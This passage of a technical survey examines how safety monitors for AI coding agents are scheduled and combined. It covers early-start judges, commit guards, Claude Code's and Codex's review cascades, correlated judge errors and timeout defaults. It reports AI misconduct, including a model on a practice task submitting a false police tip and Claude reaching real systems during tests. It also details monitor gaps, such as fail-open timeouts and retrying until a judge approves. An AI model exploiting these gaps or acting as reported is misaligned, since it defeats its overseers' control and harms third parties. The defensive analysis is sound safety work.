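*Speculative Safety Honeypot*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes assessing actions before the agent has chosen them. The method targets attackers who spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages, because a monitor that reads only what has already happened may recognise such an attack too late.

The method uses several small language models to simulate, in the background, what the agent might do next. The simulations form a tree of possible futures, which existing detectors can examine for danger. As the agent acts, the system removes the branches that did not happen and updates the rest. It estimates risk from how the whole tree develops, so one mistaken detection should matter less.

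The expected benefits are earlier warnings, fewer false alarms and less dependence on any single detector. The abstract gives no figures for these benefits or for the work wasted on wrong guesses. That waste could be large if the simulations have to be exact. If they were only as accurate as the action chains in Chen and colleagues' test, about one in 40 three-step predictions would be correct.

A rough prediction may still be enough to start a check early. If the simulation shows that the agent is likely to delete branches, the harness can start the deep judge on the user's request and the project's history, even without knowing the exact pattern. A simulated danger is a better reason to start a check than to block an action, because an unneeded check wastes computing, while blocking the agent over something it was never going to do causes more harm.

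### Verdicts that go out of date

The earlier a check finishes, the more the world can change before the action runs. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such changes make an agent's planned action unsafe, using 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone access.

Suppose an agent is about to publish a data snapshot that has passed validation, but another program first adds a note for auditors, which changes the snapshot's version number from 17 to 18. Publishing is still safe, but it wouldn't be if the number had changed because the snapshot had now failed validation. A check based only on the version number would block publication in both cases.

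The researchers compared several commit guards, quick checks made at the moment an action takes effect. In their main test, they had another program change the data at the worst possible time. The table gives results for 3,520 scripted decisions per guard. The third column covers only the 1,600 cases in which the change was harmless.

| Guard | Unsafe changes made | Harmless cases blocked | Actions completed safely |
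|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check first, then write as a separate step | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Block if anything has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Block if the record's version has changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Test the safety conditions again while writing | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The last guard did best because it tests only the facts that matter, in the same database operation as the change. It took a median of 0.19 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time any AI judge takes. Checking in a separate step failed because the researchers placed the change between the two steps. When changes instead arrived at random times, the gap between the steps was so short that at most 0.2% of attempts were unsafe.

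In the random-timing test, agents that paused for 0.3 seconds after a check and then wrote without checking again made an unsafe change in 66% of attempts under the heaviest load. That load was extreme, with 16 programs each making 20 changes a second, but a deep judge can take more than ten times as long as that pause, which leaves more time for the data to change. An approval from a deep judge therefore needs to be followed by a quick commit guard whenever others can change the same data.

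The best guard protects only against the dangers its designer wrote down. Zheng and colleagues tested it on five that the designer had not written down, including a file that another job had just started using and an approval that had expired, and it missed all five every time. A permission that someone withdraws at the last moment is also a problem if a separate service stores it. When the system checked the permission with that service and then made the change, 9.1% of decisions in the worst-case test were unsafe.

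The harness also has to keep its own record of what the judge reviewed. In a test with real model proposals, 4.9% of decisions were unsafe when the guard relied on a version number the agent supplied, because some models wrote the wrong number and it happened to match the new version. No decisions were unsafe when the system recorded the number itself.

For the branch deletion, the harness could record the last commit on each branch when the deep judge starts. It would then delete a branch only if that commit was still the latest. This would block some harmless deletions, but it would protect work a colleague added during the check.

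Starting the deep judge earlier makes its verdict older only if the verdict has to wait, for example because the judge finished before the agent had written the whole command. If the judge starts 0.3 seconds sooner and the harness releases the action 0.3 seconds sooner, the verdict is the same age at release. The agent's edits during the check can also make a verdict out of date.

The explanation an agent receives after a guard blocks its action affects what it does next. When retrying was never safe, agents still retried 48.2% of the time if they learned only that the version had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy of the data. They retried 1.6% of the time if the notice named the failed condition and its current value. A harness that blocks an action because of a stale verdict should therefore tell the agent what changed.

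### Speed tests and safety tests

The experiments with AOSpec and TomasuLLM measured speed on ordinary tasks, where nobody was trying to misuse the agent. TomasuLLM's researchers examined 4,010 decisions on whether to commit early work and found no wrongly accepted results. They also planted 20 hidden problems, such as outdated files, and the system caught or avoided all of them. This is good evidence that early work can stay isolated until the system confirms it. It does not show that the actions were safe, because none of the four checks tests for harm.

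SafeSpec and the reasoning monitor were tested against attacks, but their checks always began at a fixed point, after each segment or step. None of these tests compared the same deep judge starting at different times. A researcher could do this by replaying recorded actions, as Chen and colleagues did, with some dangerous actions included, and starting the deep judge at a different time in each replay.

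## Deployed products: how monitors are scheduled in practice

Deployed products check AI agents on three schedules. Some run checks while the agent works, some hold each action until it has been checked, and some review the record after the agent finishes. Their makers describe these schedules in detail but publish almost nothing about how long the checks take.

### Input checks that run while the agent works

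OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, runs some checks in parallel with the agent by default. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, an input check receives the same user request as the agent and starts alongside it. If the check flags the request, it raises an error and the toolkit halts the agent. With the blocking setting, the agent starts only after the check has finished.

The parallel setting saves the check's full running time once per request, and it seldom wastes work because most requests are presumably harmless. According to the guide, the agent may already have consumed tokens or run tools by the time the check flags a request. Halting the agent doesn't undo what those tools did, so the check may come too late to prevent harm. Speck avoided this problem by holding back a program's output until its checks had passed.

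Whether a tool runs before the check finishes depends on the speed of the check. In the *SAFETY SENTRY* test, the agent took 3.75 seconds per step and Safety Sentry took 1.57. If Safety Sentry were used as an input check, it would usually finish before the agent had written its first tool call. A frontier judge that took 5.6 seconds would finish during the agent's second step, after the first tool had run.

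OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to use blocking checks when starting the agent would cost or risk too much, and parallel checks when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. In its example, a blocking check looks for mathematics homework before a customer-support agent starts. The developer must choose one mode for the whole request before knowing which tools the agent will use.

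An input check also reads only the request. In the branch example, "clean up old branches" is a harmless request, so the check would probably pass it under either setting. The toolkit has other controls that run closer to the agent's actions.

| Control | What it reads | When it runs | Can a tool act before the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check, parallel | The user's request | Beside the agent | Yes |
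| Input check, blocking | The user's request | Before the agent starts | No |
| Tool check | One tool call or its result | Before or after that tool runs | Only if the check runs after the tool |
| Approval | A tool call that the developer has marked | Before the call, while the run pauses | No |
| Output check | The final reply | After the agent has finished | Yes |

Tool checks apply to functions the developer has added, but not to the toolkit's built-in tools for running shell commands, editing files or controlling a computer. An agent that deleted the branches through the built-in shell tool would bypass these checks, so the developer would have to require approval for that tool. Input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the last, so neither covers the agents in between.

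A developer can combine a parallel input check with required approval for every tool that has side effects. The agent can then read and plan while the check runs, but it pauses for approval before it changes anything. The application can save the paused run and resume it later, so the agent doesn't have to start again if a human reviewer is slow.

### Checks that run beside each other

NVIDIA's guardrail software can run several checks of the same message at once. In the tutorial *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel*, two 8-billion-parameter models run this way, one checking for unsafe content and the other for off-topic requests. If two checks take equally long, running them together halves the wait, a much larger saving than from running a fast judge alongside a slow one.

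NVIDIA recommends running checks in parallel when they don't depend on each other and spend most of their time waiting for another service, such as a model on another machine. It recommends running them in sequence when the local processor limits their speed, because starting them together may save no time and can add overhead. The same concern applies to a cheap judge and a deep judge competing for one processor. NVIDIA also recommends running checks in sequence during development, because a simple order makes faults easier to find.

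Checks that alter the message need a fixed order. For example, one check might replace phone numbers with placeholders and a second might look for threats. The second check always reads the edited text if the two run in sequence, but in parallel it may read either version depending on timing, so the result may differ between runs. NVIDIA advises running such checks in sequence.

Claude Code users can install hooks, small programs that run at set points and can rewrite an action. If a hook changes an action after the judge has reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the action, according to Anthropic's documentation. A harness that starts a deep judge early needs the same protection, because an earlier start leaves more time for something to change the action.

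### Claude Code: rules, a one-token judge, then reasoning

In Claude Code's auto mode, risky actions wait for a judge's verdict. Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers. The first two, read-only tools and edits inside the project folder, skip the judge, as do commands that the user's own rules allow. The third tier is everything else, including running shell commands, making web requests and launching helper agents.

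When auto mode begins, Claude Code suspends user rules broad enough to allow almost any program. Otherwise, the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the judge.

In the third tier, the one-token judge and the reasoning judge are the same model with different final instructions. The one-token judge runs first and takes little compute because it generates only one token. The reasoning judge then reuses the first pass's cache for most of its prompt.

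The second pass also keeps false alarms from interrupting a session. If the judge blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and prompts the user for approval again. In a session with 200 harmless third-tier actions, the one-token judge alone would block about 17, close to the limit of 20. The full cascade would block about one.

The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the judge into approving something, and the results because a file or web page may contain hostile instructions. This design could also reduce delay. The judge's prompt hardly depends on what the last tool returned, so the harness could load most of the prompt into the cache while that tool is still running.

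Some evidence becomes available only after the agent has written the command. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work runs, Anthropic's Claude Code checks whether the repository contains any and passes the result to the judge. A judge that started while the agent was still writing would lack this result and might have to start over when it arrived.

Newer versions of Claude Code can leave the review to Anthropic's servers. Claude Code asks for the review in the same request that generates the agent's next step, so it doesn't need to send the judge a separate request. The server could in principle begin judging before the agent's model has finished writing, but Anthropic doesn't say when the check starts. If the server returns no verdict for an action, Claude Code denies the action.

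One review can also cover several later events. When a command needs network access from inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent lists the hosts to contact, and the judge reviews the list together with the command. After approval, a fast, simple rule checks each connection against the list without calling the slower judge again. In an optional feature called Code Mode, the judge reads a whole program once before it runs and does not review the tool calls inside it, so it has to predict what the program will do.

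The judge reviews a helper agent's task before the helper starts, each risky action while it runs, and the full record when it finishes. If the last review finds a problem, the main agent still receives the helper's report, with a warning attached. The helper has already acted by then, but the warning can keep the main agent from building on those actions.

### Codex: a sandbox and one reviewer

Codex mostly uses a sandbox, rather than a model, to decide which of an agent's actions need review. The sandbox lets the agent read files, edit within a set folder and run local commands. In Auto-review mode, a second agent reviews requests to do anything else. The reviewer considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. When Trębacz and colleagues described it in April 2026, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 on a low reasoning setting.

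In their snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests it received. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In manual mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. The researchers note that the ratios depend on the work and on how the sandbox is set up.

Fixed rules further reduce the reviewer's workload. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes rules that let its engineers' agents perform routine lookups, such as viewing proposed code changes, outside the sandbox without approval. The company's network policy lets Codex reach expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

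Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, studied the source code of eleven coding agents and found that Codex has a safeguard to help ensure that such rules match the right commands. A rule can include examples of commands that it should and should not match, and Codex checks the rule against these examples when it loads the rule.

The study found that Codex and Claude Code both apply fixed rules first, then a model's review, then a further barrier such as a question to the user or the limits of the sandbox. Some of the other agents use methods that need less computation. OpenHands, an open-source agent, has its own model rate the risk of each action while writing it, which needs no separate call but relies on the agent to judge itself. Hermes, another open-source agent, has an optional judge that can approve, deny or escalate, and may write at most 16 tokens. OpenCode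 uses detailed rules about commands and has no model that classifies risk.

### Why both products check in sequence

Anthropic says it made this choice to limit computing costs. Reasoning carefully about every action would keep false alarms low but use far more computing, and most actions pass the one-token judge. The shared cache reduces the computing further when the monitors run in sequence, but starting them at the same time would lose much of that saving when the prompt is new.

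Anthropic may also have a commercial reason to avoid wasted runs. In August 2026, it stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the judge's tokens. If it started the reasoning pass for every third-tier action, it would pay for the extra runs on those plans itself.

Codex has even less to gain from running its two stages in parallel. An early start saves at most the running time of the faster stage, and the sandbox's rules take almost no time. If Codex sent all 10,000 actions in the snapshot to the reviewer without waiting for the sandbox, it would run nearly 14 times as many reviews and save almost no time. The wait would shorten noticeably only if the reviewer started before Codex had finished writing a request.

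These explanations fit the published designs, but neither company reports trying and rejecting a parallel start. A sequential design may simply have been easier to build. Trębacz and colleagues describe Auto-review as slower but more secure than letting Codex run unchecked.

The developers also choose which figures to publish. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the feature may have a small effect on tool-call delay but gives no number. OpenAI says it monitors the delay added by Auto-review, but its description of the system gives no measurement. None of these documents compares a sequential schedule with a parallel one on the same traffic.

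*Shall We Approve?* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It runs different approval systems in one test harness, so that each decides on the same commands. The harness rolls back any command that the approver blocks. Claude Code's auto mode runs separately in its own software, with the same model as the agent. This setup helps compare the approvers' judgement. A similar test of schedules would keep the approver fixed and change only when it starts.

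### What a 99% approval rate means for working ahead

Codex could save more time by letting the agent continue while the reviewer decides, because the reviewer nearly always approves. If each review took 5.6 seconds, the estimate for a frontier judge, the reviews would add 67 minutes of waiting over the 10,000 actions. If the agent could work throughout every review, it would avoid all of that waiting and lose about 39 seconds of work, done during the seven reviews that ended in denial.

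The real saving would be smaller, because the agent often needs the result of the action under review. Trębacz and colleagues describe many of the requests as ordinary network calls or simple Python scripts. It is unknown how many of the 720 requests left the agent with other useful work to do.

A high approval rate justifies letting the agent prepare its next steps during the review, but not running the action before the review finishes. If Codex ran all 720 requests immediately and reviewed them afterwards, the seven that the reviewer denied would already have taken effect, and the reviewer's purpose is to stop such actions.

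The approval rate also depends on which requests the reviewer sees. Trębacz and colleagues measured a similar rate, 99.1%, on requests that users had already approved, so that figure measures how rarely the reviewer obstructs ordinary work. If someone were attacking the agent, the reviewer should deny more requests, and the agent would have to discard more of its early work.

Over a long session, the agent would still have to undo something fairly often. If denials occurred independently at the rate in the snapshot, 50 reviewed actions would have a 39% chance of including at least one denial. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions include a denial at Gusto, whose engineers use Claude Code's auto mode.

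### Finding an outside action months later

Some monitoring begins only after the agent has acted. At OpenAI, security software on employees' computers raises an alert when Codex does something unusual. An AI agent then reads the Codex logs, including the original request and any approval decisions, and passes its analysis to the security team. OpenAI uses the analysis to distinguish expected behaviour and honest mistakes from events that need a response. The review adds no delay to Codex's work and can use evidence that didn't exist before the action ran.

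An incident at Anthropic shows what can go wrong when an agent's mistake is discovered late. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about a killing.

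Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) that the company told the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the submission, and the police had not known about it until then.

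The harm was small because the tip had been marked as spam and nobody had forwarded it to the police, not because of Anthropic's monitoring. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted police time or misled an investigation for weeks before anyone at Anthropic knew to withdraw it, whereas a check before submission would have taken seconds.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The company withheld the names of the organisations involved and some details of each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders cannot check most of the cases. The report also covers only what Anthropic had found by then.

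After-the-fact review can miss events even when reviewers are looking for them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests for cases in which Claude had reached real computer systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked a set of tests with internet access. The company found those records in August, and they contained a fourth incident that had occurred in January.

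Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and used a cascade. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records, about 2%. Claude reviewed the flagged records. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Sending every record to Claude would have taken 52 times as many reviews. Starting Claude's reviews before the scan's results were in would have had little value, since no agent was waiting for the verdicts.

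Until that summer, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks a flagged tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This might not have stopped the police tip, because that model's task included visiting real web pages.

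A monitor can start early when an agent fills in a form, because the text reaches the site's owner only when the agent presses the submit button, unless the page sends it sooner. For example, a harness could start a deep judge when the agent opens a police tip page and hold the submission until the verdict. At 3.75 seconds per step, filling in three fields one at a time would take about 11 seconds, twice as long as the estimated 5.6-second check. The judge would have to read the last field before approving the form, but it could determine much earlier that an AI model on a practice task had no reason to send the police anything.

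## Error data: which verdict should count when judges disagree

When the deep judge starts early, it may reject an action that the cheap judge has allowed. This conflict cannot arise in a cascade. The designer has to decide which verdict counts and what the harness does if either verdict is late or never arrives.

### Five rules for combining verdicts

1. Either judge can block the action.
2. Both judges must object before the harness blocks it.
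3. The deep judge's verdict is final.
4. A third judge or a human decides when the two disagree.
5. The harness combines the judges' scores and blocks the action if the total is high enough.

Let m_c and m_d be the miss rates of the cheap and deep judges, and f_c and f_d their false alarm rates. If the judges' errors are independent and either judge can block, a dangerous action gets through only when both miss it, and a harmless one gets through only when neither objects:

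miss rate = m_c·m_d

false alarm rate = f_c + f_d − f_c·f_d

If both must object, the formulas change places:

miss rate = m_c + m_d − m_c·m_d

false alarm rate = f_c·f_d

The table applies these formulas to judges that each miss 10% of dangerous actions and block 5% of harmless ones. The last column gives the earliest time the harness can release an action.

| Rule | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Earliest release |
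|---|---|---|---|
| Either judge can block | 1% | 9.75% | When both have allowed it |
| Both must object | 19% | 0.25% | When either has allowed it |
| Deep verdict is final | 10% | 5% | When the deep judge has allowed it |
| A third, equally good judge settles disagreements | 2.8% | 0.7% | When two have allowed it |

Letting either judge block an action reduces misses but adds false alarms, and requiring both to object does the reverse. Only using the third judge to settle their disagreements reduces both misses and false alarms. It would have to read the 18% of dangerous actions and 9.5% of harmless ones on which the other two disagree.

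All these gains depend on the judges making different mistakes. If they always made the same ones, every rule would give the same result as a single judge.

### Shared errors

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested whether judges make errors independently, using 1,119 proposed agent actions, including 560 dangerous ones that a monitor should block. The judges were four language models and a set of 174 rules that match patterns in a command's text. Two of the models, Anthropic's small Haiku and large Opus, each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions. When one of them missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time.

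The table shows what this overlap does to each rule. The last column is calculated from Yang's counts.

| Pair | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | At least one misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 1.1% | 5.2% | 15.9% |
| Text rules and Opus | 1.4% | 1.3% | 22.7% |

If either judge can block an action, the miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that both judges miss, so Opus works much better with the text rules than with Haiku. If both must object, the miss rate is the share that at least one judge misses, and Opus works better with Haiku. A cascade blocks only when both judges object, so it misses fewer dangerous actions when the judges tend to miss the same ones. On harmless actions, the judges' mistakes should differ, because the deep judge has to clear what the cheap judge wrongly flagged.

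A third judge helps much less than the formula predicts. If Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model, had settled the disagreements between Haiku and Opus, the three would have missed 69 of the 560 actions, or 12.3%. They would have missed 4.3% if their individual error rates were the same but their errors were independent. This arrangement would have done worse than Haiku or Opus alone, partly because Sonnet missed 17% by itself.

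Yang's result for text rules is less well supported than the result for pairs of models. The rules and all three main test sets came from Yang's project, whose team had added rules after seeing some of the test cases fail. The tests included no attacker who adapted to the judges. On one of the three sets, which covers cloud services and similar infrastructure, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions. On another team's collection of risky shell commands, the overlap between the rules' errors and the models' errors was about halfway between the level expected if they were independent and the maximum possible.

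*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured shared errors among models choosing the better of two responses, which is a different task from judging actions. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each 91% to 93% accurate. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the models err on exactly the same items. All three models made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance.

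Choosing judges from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. In the newer tests, the developer mattered less. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's. In Yang's study, a DeepSeek judge shared errors with the OpenAI and Anthropic judges about as strongly as the Anthropic judges did with each other.

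Pairing a frontier model with a small open model made a larger difference. In Hossain and colleagues' test, their errors had a correlation of only 0.07. That low correlation is a reason to use a small open model as the cheap judge if either judge can block an action, although the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

Similar training data and methods are plausible causes of shared errors, but some cases are hard for every judge. Yang estimated that difficulty explains 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the calculation method. Hossain and colleagues tested one training method by fine-tuning three small models on preference data. The correlation fell from 0.174 to 0.153, so that method alone does not seem to produce the overlap among frontier models.

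A cheap judge can also learn errors from a larger model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two fast classifiers, Jev and Decider, that score text against a list of criteria. An OpenAI model labelled part of Decider's training data. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, three ordinary language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

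Some of these errors may be defensible answers. On the test sets where several people rated each item, the raters had disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. Still, the result suggests that a second opinion is least useful when the cheap judge is confident. When Rao and Callison-Burch sent only the uncertain cases to a language model, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with cut-offs chosen in hindsight. On most test sets, though, a cascade that matched the best language model cost less than half as much.

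### Combining scores

A judge that returns a score gives the harness more information than one that returns only allow or block. The harness could take a weighted average of the two judges' scores, so that a strong objection from one outweighs a mild approval from the other. The weights need to account for errors the judges share, or the harness will count one mistake as two pieces of evidence.

Hossain and colleagues propose a way to discount agreement between similar judges. For two judges that agree and whose errors have correlation ρ, the weight of their agreement is:

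2/√(2 + 2ρ)

A single judge has a weight of 1. Two independent judges have a combined weight of 1.41, and two with a correlation of 0.56 have a combined weight of 1.13. At that correlation, the second objection therefore adds less than a third of what an independent one would.

The discount was not generally better than simple voting. Hossain and colleagues trained a program to choose among four voting rules, including one based on this formula. Given 100 labelled examples from each of eight other data sets, the program chose a plain majority vote for all eight.

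Confidence scores can also decide which cases go to a human, but this misses mistakes the judge makes confidently. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a model label tools by what they can do, such as spend money or delete files. When a user's rule banned one of these categories, the labels let through 14% of the tools in it. Sending uncertain labels to the user reduced this to 11%, but raised the share of permitted tools stopped unnecessarily from 4% to 7%.

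### Claude Code's two-stage results

Claude Code's cascade blocks an action only if both judges object, because the deep judge can remove a block but never add one. Anthropic's figures for the cheap judge alone and for the full cascade therefore allow estimates of the other rules' error rates.

The cascade's miss rate was 10.4 percentage points higher than the cheap judge's because the deep judge released dangerous actions that the cheap judge had caught.

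The first two rows of the table are measured, and the last two are calculated on the assumption that the deep judge would give the same verdicts if it read every action.

| Rule | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both must object (the cascade) | 17% | 0.4% |
| Deep verdict is final | 10.4–17% | At least 0.4% |
| Either judge can block | At most 6.6% | At least 8.5% |

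The ranges exist because nobody has published the deep judge's verdicts on the actions that the cheap judge allowed. If the deep judge's verdict were final, the miss rate would be 10.4% if it caught every dangerous action among them and 17%, the same as the cascade's, if it caught none. The overlap between Haiku and Opus suggests that it might catch about half. The miss rate would then be about 14% if the deep judge's verdict were final, and 3.3% if either judge could block.

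The false alarm rates could also be higher than the minimum. The deep judge upheld 4.7% of the cheap judge's false alarms. If it also blocked 4.7% of the harmless actions that the cheap judge allowed, the false alarm rate would be 4.7% if the deep judge's verdict were final and 12.8% if either judge could block. The real rates are probably lower, because the actions that the cheap judge allowed should look less suspicious than the ones it flagged.

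The miss rates come from only 52 actions, so each action changes a rate by almost 2 percentage points. The 17% rate corresponds to nine misses, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 6.6% rate does not correspond to a whole number of actions, so it may be an average over several runs. The rules differ by 10.4 points, or five to six actions.

Anthropic also tuned the cheap judge on these same 52 cases, which probably makes its miss rate look better than it would on new ones. Both stages ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, and the default has since changed to Sonnet 5. But a larger test with 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data showed the same pattern, with the cheap judge missing 1.8% and the cascade missing 5.7%.

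The deep judge's mistakes seem to come from its reasoning about permission. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it may treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push, which the user never mentioned and which can overwrite work on the server. Anthropic tried to correct this with new instructions but found none whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks. The cheap judge has no room for such reasoning, which seems to have been an advantage in these cases.

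In Codex, the reviewer's verdict is final for every request to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far and 0.7% of artificial prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in what the agent reads. These rates can't be compared with Claude Code's because the test cases were different.

### A human as the second judge

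Anthropic compared human and automated judgement in a study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They recorded whether the tester approved it and whether auto mode would have blocked it.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
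| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode alone blocked 937 commands (89.0%). Letting either auto mode or the human block a command would have stopped 943 (89.6%), only six more. Requiring both to object would have stopped only 137 (13.0%).

The testers were worse at catching the commands that auto mode missed, blocking only 5% of them, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. They also became less careful as a session went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

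In this artificial setting, the testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would not have harmed them. They did not know which behaviour the study was measuring. The comparison included only dangerous commands, so it gives no false alarm rates. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published when it made auto mode the default. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

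People were more careful in Yan's study, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed seven actions that went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. In one version, a model approved some of the agent's actions and sent the rest, including all seven of these, to the user. Users approved 46% of these out-of-scope actions.

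That is far below the 86% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday actions and saw at most 18 prompts, which may explain much of the difference. Some of the actions were harmless, such as a phone call to confirm a flight, which 84% of users approved. Excluding the call, the approval rate was 40%.

An action sent to a human for review may therefore still go ahead. One of Yang's judges answered "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. The judge missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if every review counts as a catch and 9.8% if none does. If people approved the reviewed actions at the rates in Yan's and Anthropic's studies, the miss rate would be between 5% and 9%. Yang reports that changing how reviews were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions.

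### When the deep judge objects after release

A late veto can occur when the harness releases an action on the cheap judge's verdict and lets the deep judge finish afterward. The right response depends on what the action has done by then. If an email is still in an outbox, the harness can delete it. If the agent has edited files, the harness can stop the agent, restore the files and the conversation from a snapshot, and tell the agent why the deep judge objected.

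If the harness can't undo the action, it should stop the agent from building on it and alert a person, who might still be able to recover a deleted branch from the server's logs or withdraw a false report. Speed matters, as it did with the false police tip.

Most late vetoes would probably be wrong, because harmless actions are much more common than dangerous ones. If 100 of 100,000 actions were dangerous, a cheap judge with Claude Code's error rates would allow about seven of them, along with 91,400 harmless ones. If the deep judge then objected to half of those seven and 0.4% of the harmless ones, it would issue about 370 late vetoes, of which three or four would be right.

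Automatic undo is a reasonable response to such vetoes, since undoing a harmless action does little harm. A person alerted 370 times to find three or four problems would soon learn to ignore the alerts. The harness should save alerts for actions it cannot undo, and ideally hold those actions until the deep verdict arrives to prevent late vetoes.

A verdict can also become irrelevant before it arrives. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* guide, when the user switches modes while a check is pending, Claude Code discards the verdict if the new mode would not have required that check. It asks the user instead, or denies the action if the new mode never involves asking the user.

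### When the deep judge is late or fails

If no verdict arrives in time, a harness that fails open runs the action and one that fails closed holds it. Microsoft's Copilot Studio fails open by default, while Claude Code fails closed. In a cascade, failing closed holds few extra actions because few need a deep verdict. If 1% of deep checks timed out at random, failing closed would raise Claude Code's false alarm rate from 0.4% to about 0.5%, while failing open would raise its miss rate from 17% to about 18%.

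If every action needs a deep verdict, failing closed would block an additional 1% of harmless actions, more than tripling a false alarm rate of 0.4%. Failing open would still add at most 1 percentage point to the miss rate. Those extra misses may be acceptable for edits that the harness can reverse, but not for a payment.

Timeouts are also unlikely to be random when someone is attacking the agent. An attacker who can slow the judge down, perhaps with a very long command, can get any action past a harness that fails open. If the harness fails closed, the same trick only stops the agent from working.

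Codex treats a missing verdict differently from a denial. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide, when a review times out, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. When the reviewer denies an action, Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it not to seek the same result by another route. The agent must then find a much safer alternative or stop and ask the user.

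An agent that mistakes a timeout for a denial may abandon a good plan, while one that mistakes a denial for a timeout may keep retrying until the judge wrongly approves the action. In Anthropic's test, the deep judge released about 11% of the dangerous actions it reviewed. If each attempt had the same independent chance of release, at least one of three would get through about 30% of the time.

Both companies therefore limit repeated attempts. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews. Claude Code counts some failures separately from denials. If another safety filter refuses the judge's request, Claude Code blocks the action but doesn't count the block towards the limit on denials. When Anthropic's server does the judging, ten responses in a row without a verdict can end the turn.

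When a check fails, the system can also ask a person, as Yan's prototype does whenever its classifier returns an error or an unusable answer. This works only if someone is there to reply, so an agent that runs overnight needs one of the other defaults.

With an early start, the cheap judge has usually answered by the time the deep judge is late, so the harness can also follow the cheap verdict. At Claude Code's rates, it would then miss 6.6% of dangerous actions rather than all of them. This seems a sensible default when the harness can undo the action later.

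### A decision table

The table below is a proposal based on the error rates above, and nobody has tested it as a whole. If the harness can't determine whether it could undo an action by itself, it treats the action as irreversible.

| Verdicts | Reversible action | Irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Both allow | Run it | Run it |
| Cheap judge allows, deep judge still running | Run it and keep a snapshot | Hold it |
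| Cheap judge allows, deep judge objects | Undo it and give the reason | Block it and give the reason |
| Cheap judge objects, deep judge still running | Hold it | Hold it |
| Cheap judge objects, deep judge allows | Run it | Block it unless the user approves that exact action |
| Both object | Block it | Block it |
| Deep judge times out or fails | Follow the cheap verdict | Hold it, retry the check once, then ask the user |

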